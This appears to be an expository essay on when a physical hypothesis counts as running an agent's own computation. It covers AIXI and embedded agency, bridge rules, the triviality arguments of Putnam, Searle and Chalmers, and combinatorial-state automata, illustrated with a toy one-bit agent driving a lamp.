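# When does a physical hypothesis run the agent's own computation? Formal criteria and their problems

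## What does it mean for a hypothesis about the world to contain the reasoner?

A scientist with a theory of physics is also a physical object, so a complete theory ought to cover the scientist's own thinking. A physical hypothesis here means a full description, possibly wrong, of what the world consists of and how it changes. When the reasoner is a computer program, we can ask a fairly exact question about such a hypothesis and the program's source code. Does the hypothesis describe a world in which that code runs, and if so, where and on which inputs?

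An engineer can easily tell which program an ordinary laptop is running, because the wiring diagram labels which voltage stands for a 1 and which for a 0. A bare physical hypothesis describes particles or fields without such labels, so we need a further rule to conclude from it that a certain program is running on a certain input.

Soares (2015) encountered this question in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* while trying to state the problem of naturalized induction, which asks how an agent should learn about a world that computes the agent. He needed a set of environments on which to score learning algorithms. The set of all computable environments seemed wrong, because almost none of them contain the algorithm under test. The obvious replacement is the set of environments that "embed" the algorithm, but that requires a definition of embedding, and Soares reported that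 intuitions about it had been difficult to formalize.

### Reasoners that stand outside the world

The standard idealised reasoners do not face this difficulty, because they are defined as being outside the world they reason about. Ray Solomonoff proposed one of them, Solomonoff induction, in 1964 as a method for predicting a stream of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that print bits. A program of length ℓ starts with weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so shorter programs count for more. This kind of weighting is called a universal prior. After each observed bit, the method discards every program that printed something else and predicts the next bit from the weights of the programs that remain. If the bits come from a computable probability distribution, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

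Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds actions and rewards. Its hypotheses are programs *q* that take a sequence of actions and return a sequence of observations and rewards. AIXI chooses the action that leads to the highest expected total reward, where the probability of a future comes from adding up the weights of all the programs that would produce it:

$$\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

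Here *U* is a universal computer that runs *q*, the *a*'s are actions, the *o*'s are observations and the *r*'s are rewards. The reasoner appears in this expression only as the string of actions given to *q* as input. The formula doesn't require finding the reasoner inside *q*, and it has no term that would use the result of such a search.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the screen, presses the buttons, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her choices are themselves facts about it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use the same comparison and call AIXI a Cartesian dualist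 because its policy stays fixed whatever happens in the environment.

AIXI's hypothesis class prevents it from learning that it is part of the world, however much evidence it gets. AIXI considers only environments that are lower semicomputable, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not lower semicomputable. If the environment contains another AIXI, then, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the true environment is missing from the class and the usual guarantees no longer hold. A finite reasoner can have a similar problem. Soares imagines an inductor that considers only programs taking at most *t* steps per turn. Running all those programs takes the inductor itself more than *t* steps, so any world that contains it does too, and the inductor gives probability zero to its own existence.

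Two modified versions of AIXI let a reasoner assign probabilities to things like itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a special oracle to enlarge AIXI's hypothesis class, so that the agent and its environments are at the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter view this version favorably. Their own variant, joint AIXI, uses the universal prior to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. They prove that for some action sequences its predictions never converge, even when the environment only repeats each action back, but they leave open whether the agent's own policy would ever produce such a sequence. Neither version gives a rule for finding the reasoner in a description of physics, because both represent an action as a symbol in a history rather than an event in hardware.

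Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 and modeled the agent as only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. This puts the agent in the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Soares objects that someone must first supply a probability distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the environment.

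### Bridge rules

An outside observer still has to connect physics with its data, because physical theories describe fields and particles, while the data arrive as pixels. A bridge rule is the part of a hypothesis that specifies which physical events are the agent's percepts and actions.

A toy model from the early discussions of naturalized induction shows why the choice of bridge rule matters. A reasoner receives a sequence of colours, CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY (cyan, yellow, magenta), and must predict the next ones. It supposes that it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid whose tiles are black, white or grey, and that each block of four colours represents the four neighbouring tiles. One hypothesis has a simple bridge rule (black appears as cyan, white as yellow, grey as magenta) but needs complicated laws for how tiles change. A rival has simpler laws but a more complicated bridge rule.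 Both fit the colours seen so far but predict different ones next. Since a hypothesis can simplify its physics by complicating its bridge rule, or the reverse, a preference for simple hypotheses has to count the complexity of both.

*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter 2009) counts the program needed to extract the observer's data as part of a theory's length. Let *q* be a world program, whose run is taken as the complete history *u* of a possible universe, and let *s* be a second program that reads *u* and extracts the observer's data *o*. Among the pairs (*q*, *s*) that reproduce all the observations to date, Hutter selects the one with the smallest Length(*q*) + Length(*s*). Without *s*, a very short program could pass as a theory of everything by writing the numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless binary string, because every finite string occurs somewhere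 in it, including a complete record of our universe. Hutter calls such a theory, without its *s*, a theory of nothing. Finding our universe in the string requires specifying a position, which takes as many bits as writing out the record in full.

Hutter estimates that a sensible bridge rule needs about 111 bits to locate an observer: 75 to pick out the Sun among all the stars that have ever existed, 3 for the Earth among the planets, and 33 for one person among seven billion. This is small next to his rough guess of 20,000 bytes for a naive program that simulates the standard model of particle physics with gravity. Vanessa Kosoy is much more pessimistic. She and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory in which an agent holds joint beliefs about physical states and the outputs of programs. In conversation with Filan in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*,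 an episode of the podcast AXRP, she described the translation from quantum fields to what a camera records as monstrous. I don't think the two views conflict, because Hutter's 111 bits only specify a location, while Kosoy's complaint is mostly about the decoder needed to turn the physical state at that location into observations.

Kosoy's other worry applies whatever the number of bits. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. If the agent frames its hypotheses in terms of its own percepts, "ordinary physics until all pixels are black, and a different fine-structure constant afterwards" is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "all pixels black" has a short description. A physicist would find this hypothesis absurd, because a fundamental law would have to be very complicated to single out one covered camera among all the objects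 in the universe.

A bridge rule of Hutter's kind is meant only to locate a stream of data, whether or not anything nearby is reasoning about that stream. His stand-in for the observer is a video camera, and his program *s* would work just as well if the camera had no computer attached. Kosoy proposes that the agent instead start by looking for its own source code in the hypothetical universe and then read off the inputs on which the code is running. In her theory, an operation called the bridge transform performs this search.

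### What an answer is for

Finding my code in a hypothesis is most directly useful for predicting percepts. If a hypothesis describes a universe that runs my code on a certain input, and the hypothesis is true, I should expect to see that input. I can more or less ignore a hypothesis in which my code never runs.

A hypothesis that contains the agent also raises the question of what her choice controls. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots that run Emmy's source code and have the same past experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though her decision controls both. A bridge rule that assigns the agent a single output channel settles this in advance, without argument. A rule that finds every place where the code runs at least includes the second robot, but a decision theory is still needed to work out what that implies for her choice.

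Some agents may also value computations for their own sake. Kosoy's agents care about which computations the universe runs and what those computations output, so an agent can care about a person it will never observe. On her account, a thing and a simulation of it have equal value, which many people will find hard to accept. Those people still have reason to want a criterion for when a hypothesis runs the agent's computation. A program's percepts are its inputs, so we can ask where the program receives them without taking a view on consciousness or value.

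One criterion may not be able to serve all of these purposes. Someone who works out on paper what a program will do creates a physical event that depends on the program's output, and this seems relevant to the program's choice. It is much less clear whether the program should expect to find itself being run on that paper.

### Functions, algorithms, programs and runs

So far "the code" has meant several different things. A function pairs inputs with outputs without specifying how to get from one to the other. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a function, and different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a machine can return a bit unchanged by copying it or by flipping it twice. A program is a text that expresses an algorithm in some language. A run is a physical process that carries out the program in a particular place and over a particular period.

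In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box that holds ten prizes. It can take a single prize, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, a calculation heavy enough to make the agent's hardware hot, and the box contains a thermometer that destroys everything if the agent heats up. An agent that searches for the answer to the hash and one that has it stored in memory could have exactly the same outputs on every input, but only the searching agent would set off the thermometer. A hypothesis that includes the agent's function but not its physical run will therefore predict this world incorrectly.

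Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system runs. Most accounts start from a mapping, a rule that assigns to each physical state the computational state it stands for. The engineer's labels are one such mapping. But mappings are easy to construct, and a physical hypothesis gives no basis for choosing among them.

### A one-bit agent with a lamp

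A very small agent can show most of the difficulties. Let G be a program that reads one bit and outputs one bit. We can write its behaviour as a pair (a, b), where a is the output on 0 and b is the output on 1, so there are four possible behaviours. Suppose G runs on a chip that takes its input from a light sensor and shows its output on a lamp, which is lit for 1 and dark for 0.

| Behaviour of G | In words | Lamp when the sensor reads 0 | Lamp when the sensor reads 1 |
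|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | always 0 | dark | dark |
| (0, 1) | copy the input | dark | lit |
| (1, 0) | flip the input | lit | dark |
| (1, 1) | always 1 | lit | lit |

Suppose that G has its own source code but has not yet worked out which row is the right one. (This is a silly assumption with one bit, but it is the normal situation for a realistic program.) If the sensor is taped over so that it always reads 0, the lamp depends only on the first member of the pair. The natural description is that this world runs G on input 0 but not on input 1, and a criterion ought to be able to distinguish these cases.

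A criterion for whether a hypothesis contains the reasoner has to use more than the sequence of states that actually occurs. If G copies its input, the lamp in the taped world stays dark forever, as would a lamp with a dead battery. The two worlds differ in what the lamp would have done if G's output on 0 had been different. To distinguish them, a criterion might use the physical laws, causal structure, or the reasoner's own uncertainty about G.

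The labels also cause a problem, because the function a box computes depends on them. If we read a dark lamp as 1 and a lit lamp as 0, the box whose lamp copies the sensor now has behaviour (1, 0) and flips its input, though nothing physical has changed. If we swap the labels on the sensor as well, the box goes back to copying.

### What a criterion has to get right

A criterion is useless if it is too strict for a working computer to pass. If the chip in the lamp world is executing G, the criterion should count this as a run of G and identify the input.

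A criterion for when a physical system runs the agent's computation should rule out a rock. This is difficult because, according to well-known triviality arguments, nearly every system runs nearly every computation under some natural definitions of implementation. An agent that accepted such a definition would conclude that its computation was running almost everywhere and on almost every input, so it would have no idea what to expect next.

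The answer should also not depend on an arbitrary choice of description. Swapping the lamp's labels or changing the coordinates should not affect whether a computation is running. The same world can be described in terms of tennis balls or atoms, and it would be strange if G were running under one description but not the other. This requirement is in tension with the previous two, because recognising the chip as a computer at all requires some mapping, and the criterion has to allow that mapping without allowing every other one.

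In other cases, people have no clear intuition. It seems too much to demand a particular answer in advance for these, but the criterion should return something an agent can use. One such case involves copies. Kosoy starts with two servers in different rooms running the same AI, moves them into one room, and then replaces them with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. At some point "two copies" stops being the obvious description, but it is hard to say where. Her own answer is that the number of copies has no meaning. Another case involves predictors, as when the chip is removed from the lamp world and a person who has read G's source code works out the output and switches the lamp by hand.

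In the remaining case, the chip carries out every step of G on encrypted bits, and the key is destroyed. A mapping from the chip's states to the states of G still exists, but it has to undo the encryption. A criterion lenient enough to allow that much decoding may also count the rock as running G.

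## Does every physical system run every computation?

The most permissive criterion for running a computation is the simple mapping account. It requires only that some rule pairs the physical states a system goes through with the right computational states in the right order. Philosophers have objected that nearly every system meets this criterion since at least 1978, when Ian Hinckfuss raised the case of a pail of water in the sun in a discussion at the Australasian Association of Philosophy. The water is full of microscopic activity, which for a short time might happen to match the functional organisation of a human being. Ten years later, in an appendix to *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), argued that under the right interpretation even his wall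 runs WordStar, a word processor of the time. In a passage reproduced in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument*, he separates this point, that physics has no built-in symbols, from his better-known Chinese Room argument, which was meant to show that symbols have no built-in meaning.

All three were arguing about minds. If running the right program is enough for having a mind, and a rock runs every program, then a rock has a mind. But the proofs don't depend on any claim about minds, so they apply equally to a reasoner looking for its own code.

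### Putnam's rock

A finite-state automaton is a machine with finitely many unstructured states and a rule for moving between them. Putnam began with automata that have no inputs or outputs, so each state has exactly one successor. His example alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock runs this automaton from 12:00 to 12:07, he needs a mapping under which the rock goes through ABABABA, one state per minute. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in detail before answering it.

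Putnam first argues that the rock is never in the same maximal state twice. A maximal state is the rock's complete physical makeup. Radiation and gravity from some natural clock reach every ordinary object, so its maximal state keeps changing. Putnam calls this the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior. Chalmers thinks there may be exceptions, since signals from several sources might cancel out, but he doesn't press the objection because a theorem about every noncyclic system would still be striking.

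Putnam next cuts the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s<sub>1</sub> be the set of all maximal states the rock goes through from 12:00 up to (but not including) 12:01, let s<sub>2</sub> be the same for the following minute, and so on up to s<sub>7</sub>. No maximal state recurs, so these sets don't overlap. He defines a physical state *a* as "in s<sub>1</sub> or s<sub>3</sub> or s<sub>5</sub> or s<sub>7</sub>" and a physical state *b* as "in s<sub>2</sub> or s<sub>4</sub> or s<sub>6</sub>". Logicians call such an either-or state a disjunction. The mapping takes *a* to A and *b* to B.

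| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s<sub>1</sub> | s<sub>2</sub> | s<sub>3</sub> | s<sub>4</sub> | s<sub>5</sub> | s<sub>6</sub> | s<sub>7</sub> |
| Disjunctive state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Automaton state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

The same construction works for other physical systems and other automata. For a machine that cycles through three states, ABCABCA, we can map s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>4</sub> and s<sub>7</sub> to A, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>5</sub> to B, and s<sub>3</sub> and s<sub>6</sub> to C, without changing what the rock does.

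Some people object that Putnam's states change their meaning with time. Chalmers thinks this misreads the proof, because Putnam uses times only to pick out sets of physical conditions, and each set stays the same once picked out. Others object that disjunctions of these conditions are unnatural. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection either, since he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

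Putnam's mapping contains a great deal of information. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that anyone who knew the mapping could in principle connect a monitor to a rock and display the program's correct output. But writing down the mapping requires first working out which states the program goes through, so the rock doesn't help compute the output.

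### Transitions that never happen

Chalmers's own objections concern what the rock would have done in other circumstances. A computer in a given state reliably goes to the next one, even if someone opens a window. The rock is open to outside influences, and Putnam defined its states from the conditions that actually held between 12:00 and 12:07 that day. If the conditions had been slightly different at 12:03, the rock might have gone from *a* to a physical state in neither group.

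Putnam tried to show that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*. He imagined a mathematically omniscient being who knows that the rock is in *a* at a given moment and knows the conditions at the rock's boundary. Using another of Putnam's premises, the Principle of Continuity, this being can identify the rock's exact maximal state and calculate what follows. But the calculation also uses the boundary conditions at later times. Chalmers replies that using them is illegitimate, and not much more informative than deriving the rock's next state from a description of that next state.

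Chalmers's other objection is that an automaton usually has more transitions than a single run uses. Suppose the machine that alternates between A and B also has a rule that C leads to D. A system that implements the machine must have some physical state corresponding to C, and if it were in that state, it would have to move to a state corresponding to D. Putnam's mapping assigns no physical state to C, because the run never reached C. Putnam has matched only a trace of the automaton, the list of states it visits on one run. For the same reason, Chalmers thinks it almost certain that Searle's wall does not run WordStar.

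Chalmers therefore gives a stricter definition. A system implements an automaton without inputs if its physical states can be mapped onto all the automaton's states so that, for every rule "P leads to Q", the system would go from any physical state that maps to P into one that maps to Q. Putnam had objected in his book that claims about what would have happened rest on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his conditionals don't involve similarity, because they require the transition to happen in all, or perhaps most, situations where the system is in the relevant state, much as a law of nature holds everywhere.

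### A clock and a dial

Very simple objects can satisfy the stricter definition. Chalmers himself shows this by adding a clock and a dial to the system. The clock reliably goes through a sequence of states whatever happens around it. The dial has as many settings as we need and stays at its current one. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial. He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs.

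Let [*i*, *j*] be the physical state with the clock at *i* and the dial at *j*. The system reliably goes from [1, *j*] to [2, *j*], then [3, *j*], and so on. Suppose the dial is actually at 1. We map [1, 1] to the automaton's initial state, [2, 1] to that state's successor, and so on. If some of the automaton's states never come up, we map [1, 2] to one of them, and [2, 2], [3, 2] and the rest to the states that follow it. We repeat this with new dial settings until every automaton state has at least one physical counterpart, which must happen eventually because the automaton has finitely many states.

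Whatever state the system is in, one tick of the clock now takes it to a physical state that maps to the correct successor. In the example with A, B, C and D, if D leads back to C, a dial at 1 gives ABAB and a dial at 2 would have given CDCD. The only remaining problem is that the final tick has no successor, which Chalmers deals with by assuming a clock with infinitely many states. He thinks most continuous physical systems probably contain one.

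The theorem is so easy to repair because automata without inputs have almost no structure. Each state leads to only one next state, so a diagram of the machine consists of lines that may join and always end in loops. Chalmers concludes that such automata are the wrong tool for describing a mind. A videotape of someone's life could go through the same sequence of states as the person, but only the person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

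### A notebook that tests for primes

An automaton with inputs and outputs has rules that give the next state and an output for each combination of current state and input. Putnam conceded that a rock can't implement every such automaton, because we can't choose freely what counts as an input or an output. But he argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Functionalists hold that having a mind depends on internal organisation as well as behaviour, and if Putnam is right, the internal organisation adds nothing. Godfrey-Smith, in *Online Papers*, similarly sums up the charge behind these arguments as the claim that a functional description either applies trivially to any complex system or only describes behaviour.

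Putnam's proof again covers only the inputs that actually arrive. Adding a clock doesn't help, because a clock ticks the same way whatever the input, while the automaton's next state may depend on the input. Regrouping the states doesn't help much either. Two different combinations of state and input can lead to the same physical state, which the mapping might then have to send to two different automaton states.

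Chalmers removes the conflict by adding an input memory, a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, such as a notebook that lists all the inputs so far. He proves that any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour.

This time the physical states have the form [*j*, *i*<sub>1</sub>, …, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>], where *j* is the dial setting and the rest is the list of inputs in the notebook. We map [1], the state with the dial at 1 and an empty notebook, to the automaton's starting state. We map each longer state [1, *i*<sub>1</sub>, …, *i*<sub>*n*</sub>] to the state the automaton would reach after those inputs. Any automaton states left over get new dial settings, as before. Different input histories leave different lists in the notebook, so no physical state has to map to two automaton states. Each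 new input adds an item to the list, and the resulting physical state maps to the correct next state of the automaton. The outputs are right because we assumed that the system has the right input-output behaviour for all inputs.

A box that prints 0 at every step, whatever its input, has the same input-output behaviour as a machine that receives a number, tests whether it is prime while printing 0 at each step, and then prints 0 whatever the result. If we give the box a notebook and a dial, it implements the prime tester. For instance, when the notebook reads "7, blank", the mapping may take the box's state to the one in which the tester has ruled out 2 as a divisor and is about to try 3, even though the box hasn't divided anything. Chalmers finds this result quite counterintuitive but accepts that, for automata of this kind, we seem to be stuck with it.

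He also argues for the same collapse without using the notebook. By a standard theorem of automata theory, any two finite automata with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler automaton that also has that behaviour. If the simpler automaton is enough to produce the behaviour, one can plausibly treat everything else in the two machines as irrelevant detail. Two people who behaved alike in all circumstances would then be mentally alike, whatever went on inside them.

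The arguments differ in how many systems they cover and in how close a match they establish.

| Argument | Physical systems | Computations they run | What the match covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinckfuss's pail | A pail of water in the sun | A human's functional organisation | A short period, by chance |
| Searle's wall | Any physical system | Any program | Whatever an interpreter reads into it |
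| Putnam's rock | Every ordinary open system | Every automaton without inputs | One actual run |
| Chalmers's clock and dial | Any system that contains both | Every automaton without inputs | All transitions, including those that never occur |
| Chalmers's input memory and dial | Any system that contains both | Every automaton with the same input-output behaviour | All transitions, for every input |

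### The lamp with a roll of paper

The input-memory result applies to the toy agent G, which reads a bit from a light sensor and shows its output on a lamp. Suppose G reads the sensor, deliberates for 99 steps with the lamp dark, and at step 100 lights the lamp if the bit was 1. In a second box, a delay switch holds the sensor's first reading for 100 steps and then passes it to the lamp. The second box also has a dial, and a roll of paper that records the sensor's reading at every step.

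Both boxes have the same input-output behaviour, so by Chalmers's construction the second one implements G. After 40 steps, a roll of paper that begins with a 1 stands for the state G would be in 40 steps after reading a 1. Although the second box only waits, it counts as running the whole deliberation.

The criterion still distinguishes the four possible behaviours of G. If we fix the labels on the sensor and the lamp, a box that copies its input can't implement a G that flips it, or a G whose output is constant. Taping over the sensor doesn't change this. Chalmers argues that people who are blind, deaf and paralysed still implement automata with inputs, because their internal states would change in the right way if something stimulated their visual cortex. Likewise, the chip behind the tape would change state in the right way if it received a signal.

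However, the criterion does not distinguish between programs with the same behaviour. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent that searches for an answer sets off a thermometer, while an agent with the answer in memory does not. If both reply at the same moment and the second also keeps a record of its inputs, then by this criterion the second agent is also running the search. A reasoner that used the criterion to predict the temperature of its own hardware would get it wrong.

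### What triviality does to a reasoner

A physical hypothesis describes a whole world, which receives no inputs from outside. So we can't assume that the more demanding treatment of inputs will block the clock-and-dial result. To apply that treatment, we would first have to specify which part of the world is the sensor and which is the lamp, and the hypothesis doesn't include that information. If we instead treat the world as a single system without inputs, the result applies to every hypothesis whose world contains a clock and a dial. Such a world implements both G with the bit 0 already stored and G with the bit 1 already stored.

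The consequence for inference follows from Bayes' rule. Let *C* be the statement that the world contains a run of my code. After learning *C*, my probability for a hypothesis *h* should be

$$P(h\mid C)=\frac{P(C\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(C\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

If every hypothesis contains my code, then *P*(*C* | *h*) is always 1, so the denominator is also 1 and the right-hand side is just *P*(*h*). I therefore learn nothing about which world I am in from the fact that I exist. One could accept this, since most people don't learn much physics from their own existence.

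The loss of percepts is much more serious. Suppose G gives probability ½ to a world where tape covers its sensor, so the sensor always reads 0, and ½ to a world where a bright light shines on the sensor, so it always reads 1. G then receives input 1. With a sensible criterion, the taped world contains no run of G on input 1, so G can rule it out. With a trivial criterion, both worlds contain runs of G on 0 and on 1, so both stay at ½. The same is true of any later observation, so an agent using a trivial criterion never learns anything.

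A trivial criterion also doesn't help an agent choose an action. Suppose G outputs 0 and some mapping makes a rock count as a run of G. If G had output 1, the rock would have been the same and we would have needed a different mapping. Nothing about the rock depends on G's output, so the agent has no reason to take the rock into account.

### Replies that accept some triviality

Several philosophers accept some or all of the triviality result but deny that it is as damaging as it looks. Schweizer treats implementation as something observers ascribe to a physical system rather than a property the system has by itself. He can still say, for practical purposes, that hardware designed and built by people performs genuine computations. But on his view, there is no fact about which computations a system is running when nobody is interpreting it. This is awkward for a reasoner trying to find itself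 in a hypothetical universe, because the only interpreter it is sure to care about is itself, which it has yet to find.

Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, also grants that everything computes everything. He argues that any claim about implementation assumes a particular way of regarding the system computationally, which he calls a labelling scheme. Once the context has settled the scheme, whether the system runs a given program is a substantive question. He also argues that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for choosing one scheme over another. This works well for the laptop, where the engineer has a wiring diagram. But the question has no answer without a context, and a bare physical hypothesis doesn't include a context. A labelling scheme for the whole world would be something like a bridge rule, so the agent would again have to weigh bridge rules against each other.

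*Computational Implementation* (2016) takes physical realisation as a primitive concept instead of defining it, on the grounds that most interesting concepts in philosophy, such as cause and knowledge, have resisted non-circular definition. It applies this view to the arguments of Putnam and Searle. The approach is little use to a program that has to check millions of hypotheses and needs a rule it can apply, though people may well be able to recognise a computer without a definition.

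Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, accepts Chalmers's point that rocks don't implement complex structured machines, but argues that a milder problem remains. He describes an electronic gate with two inputs and three voltage bands: below 2.5 volts, from 2.5 to 5, and above 5. The output is in the top band if both inputs are, in the bottom band if at least one input is, and otherwise in the middle band. The gate is an AND gate, which outputs 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, whether we read only the top band as 1 or the top two bands as 1. But when both inputs are at 3 volts, the gate computes the AND of 0 and 0 on the first reading and the AND of 1 and 1 on the second.

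Both readings get every transition right and use voltage, an ordinary physical property. Shagrir concludes that a machine built from such gates could run two instances of the same program at once, in different states. Chalmers had already allowed that one piece of matter might support more than one mind. Accepting this means giving up the idea that each machine runs a single complex program in a single state. A reasoner could probably manage with this uncertainty, because being unsure which of two inputs it has is much better than being unsure among every possible input.

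Chalmers accepts that the triviality results hold for finite-state automata, even those with inputs. He thinks this is because these automata treat each state as a single item with no internal parts, which lets one line in a notebook stand for an entire stage of a primality test. So he replaces them with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of components, each with its own update rule. To run the prime tester on this account, the box would need a separate part for each component of the tester's state, and those parts would have to affect one another as the components do.

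## Does matching the causal structure of a computation rule out spurious cases?

The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a list of components [S<sup>1</sup>, …, S<sup>*n*</sup>], each with finitely many possible values, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. Each component has a rule that determines its next value from the current state and inputs.

To implement such an automaton, according to Chalmers, a physical system must divide into distinct regions, one for each component. A mapping pairs the physical states of each region with the values of its component, and there are similar mappings for inputs and outputs. The automaton's transitions have the form

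$$([I^1,\ldots,I^k],[S^1,\ldots,S^n])\;\to\;([S'^1,\ldots,S'^n],[O^1,\ldots,O^l])$$

For every state-transition rule, if the system were in a state and receiving inputs that map to the left-hand side, this would cause it to enter a state and produce outputs that map to the right-hand side. As with his simpler automata, the condition also covers transitions that never occur.

### A chip with three cells

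Suppose the chip that runs the toy agent G has three one-bit cells. The first stores the sensor's reading and the second stores a setting, 0 for "copy" and 1 for "flip". The third drives the lamp. At each step the first two cells keep their values, and the third becomes 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. The reading is already stored, so we can leave out further inputs.

The chip has eight possible states, so the definition imposes eight conditionals. The last column of the table shows a faulty chip whose third cell goes to 0 whatever the other cells hold.

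| State now (reading, setting, lamp) | Required next state | Next state of the faulty chip |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 000 | 000 |
| 010 | 011 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 100 | 101 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 | 100 |
| 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 111 | 110 | 110 |

The faulty chip violates four of the eight conditionals, so it doesn't implement the automaton. But if the stored reading is 0, the setting is "copy" and the lamp starts dark, both chips stay in 000 forever, so an observer couldn't tell them apart.

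The number of conditionals grows quickly with the number of cells. A hundred one-bit cells have 2<sup>100</sup> joint states, about 10<sup>30</sup>. In practice most cells depend on only a few others, and Chalmers allows us to check each cell against just the cells in its rule. If every cell depends on two others, 400 local conditionals are enough.

### Why regrouping states stops working

A system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that has no inputs and whose states have no parts. We can try the same construction here by putting a clock and a dial in each of three regions. The clocks tick together, and each dial has eight settings, one for each starting state of the chip. We map each region's state to the value its cell would have at that time if the chip had started in the state shown on the region's dial. As long as the three dials agree, the mapped values follow all the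 chip's transitions.

If someone turns only the first region's dial, from 000 to 100, the three regions together now stand for a reading of 1, a setting of 0 and a dark lamp, so the lamp should light at the next step. But the first dial doesn't affect the third region, which goes on following the history that starts from 000, in which the lamp stays dark. Grouping the third region's states differently would not help, because that region enters the same physical state whether or not someone turned the first dial, while the automaton's rule requires a lit lamp in one case and a dark lamp in the other.

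This result depends on the requirement of distinct regions. Without it, we could take a single clock and dial that implements the eight-state machine and define "the reading is 1" as the disjunction of all the physical states that map to 100, 101, 110 or 111. If we defined the other cells' values in the same way, every conditional would hold. Chalmers proves that without some independence condition, any system that implements the unstructured automaton also implements the structured one.

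But Chalmers also worries that requiring distinct regions may be too strict. With virtual memory, a computer stores a variable wherever there is free space and finds it again with a pointer, so no fixed region corresponds to the variable. He suggests either a looser independence condition or a two-stage definition, in which the computer implements a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the original one. He leaves the details open, but a reasoner looking for itself on ordinary hardware would need them.

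### Systems that copy everything

Chalmers also found a spurious implementation that his definition fails to exclude. Suppose that at every step each region copies the contents of all the regions, along with the latest input. If three regions contain the strings *a*, *b* and *c* and the input is *I*, then all three contain *abcI* one step later. Each region then has a record of everything its new value could depend on, so we can always map its contents to the right value. This works even if someone changes only one region.

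Such a system triples in size at every step. After 100 steps its strings are about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times their original length, and a system with *n* components grows by a factor of *n* at each step. Chalmers concludes that no practically possible system has this structure, and probably no physically possible one does. He still thinks a good definition should exclude it. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each formal transition, or requiring the recorded information to be causally relevant to what the system does, but finds it unclear how to spell out either condition.

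This limit on size is enough for Chalmers, who wants to know which actual objects might have minds. It helps much less for a reasoner that considers every world program, because some describe worlds with unlimited room. A program that repeatedly joins and copies strings is only a few lines long, so a universal prior gives it a fair amount of weight. In the world it describes, the same three regions would count both as a G that copies its input and as a G that flips it.

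Short computations are also a problem in worlds like ours. If a computation starts from three one-bit cells and has no inputs, each region needs 3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049 bits after ten steps, or about seven kilobytes. This growth makes long spurious runs impossible, but a program that finishes in ten steps could have a spurious run on a cheap microcontroller.

### Brown's objections

Brown (2004), in *Implementation and indeterminacy*, argued that combinatorial-state automata are a poor model of computation because they don't represent algorithms clearly and are too loosely related to physical implementations. He also objected that they are too powerful, since they can do any computation in a single step and, without further restrictions, can "compute" uncomputable functions.

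The single-step objection follows from the definition, which allows a component's next value to depend on the whole current list in any way. For example, some components could hold the digits of a number, and another could become 1 if the number is prime and 0 otherwise. This automaton tests for primes in one transition, without dividing anything. If the list of components is infinite, a rule can also set the *n*th component to 1 exactly when the *n*th computer program eventually halts, which Turing proved no program can work out in general.

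Chalmers's 1996 paper contains at least a partial answer. It mostly uses finite lists, which excludes the infinite table of halting programs. It also uses combinatorial-state automata as a common format for other models. To find out whether a system runs a Turing machine or a C program, we translate the machine or program into one of these automata and ask whether the system implements it. A reasoner that starts from its own source code would translate that code step by step, so the intermediate stages of a search would appear in the automaton, and it would not matter that another automaton skips the search.

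Translating a program into an automaton is a bigger difficulty. Chalmers says that translating programs in languages such as LISP and C is more complicated but possible in principle. However, a program's text doesn't determine how many components its variables take up or how many machine steps each line takes. Two compilers can differ in both respects, and a computer that implements one translation may fail to implement the other. The reasoner would have to accept a family of automata as versions of itself, and the definition doesn't specify which ones belong to it.

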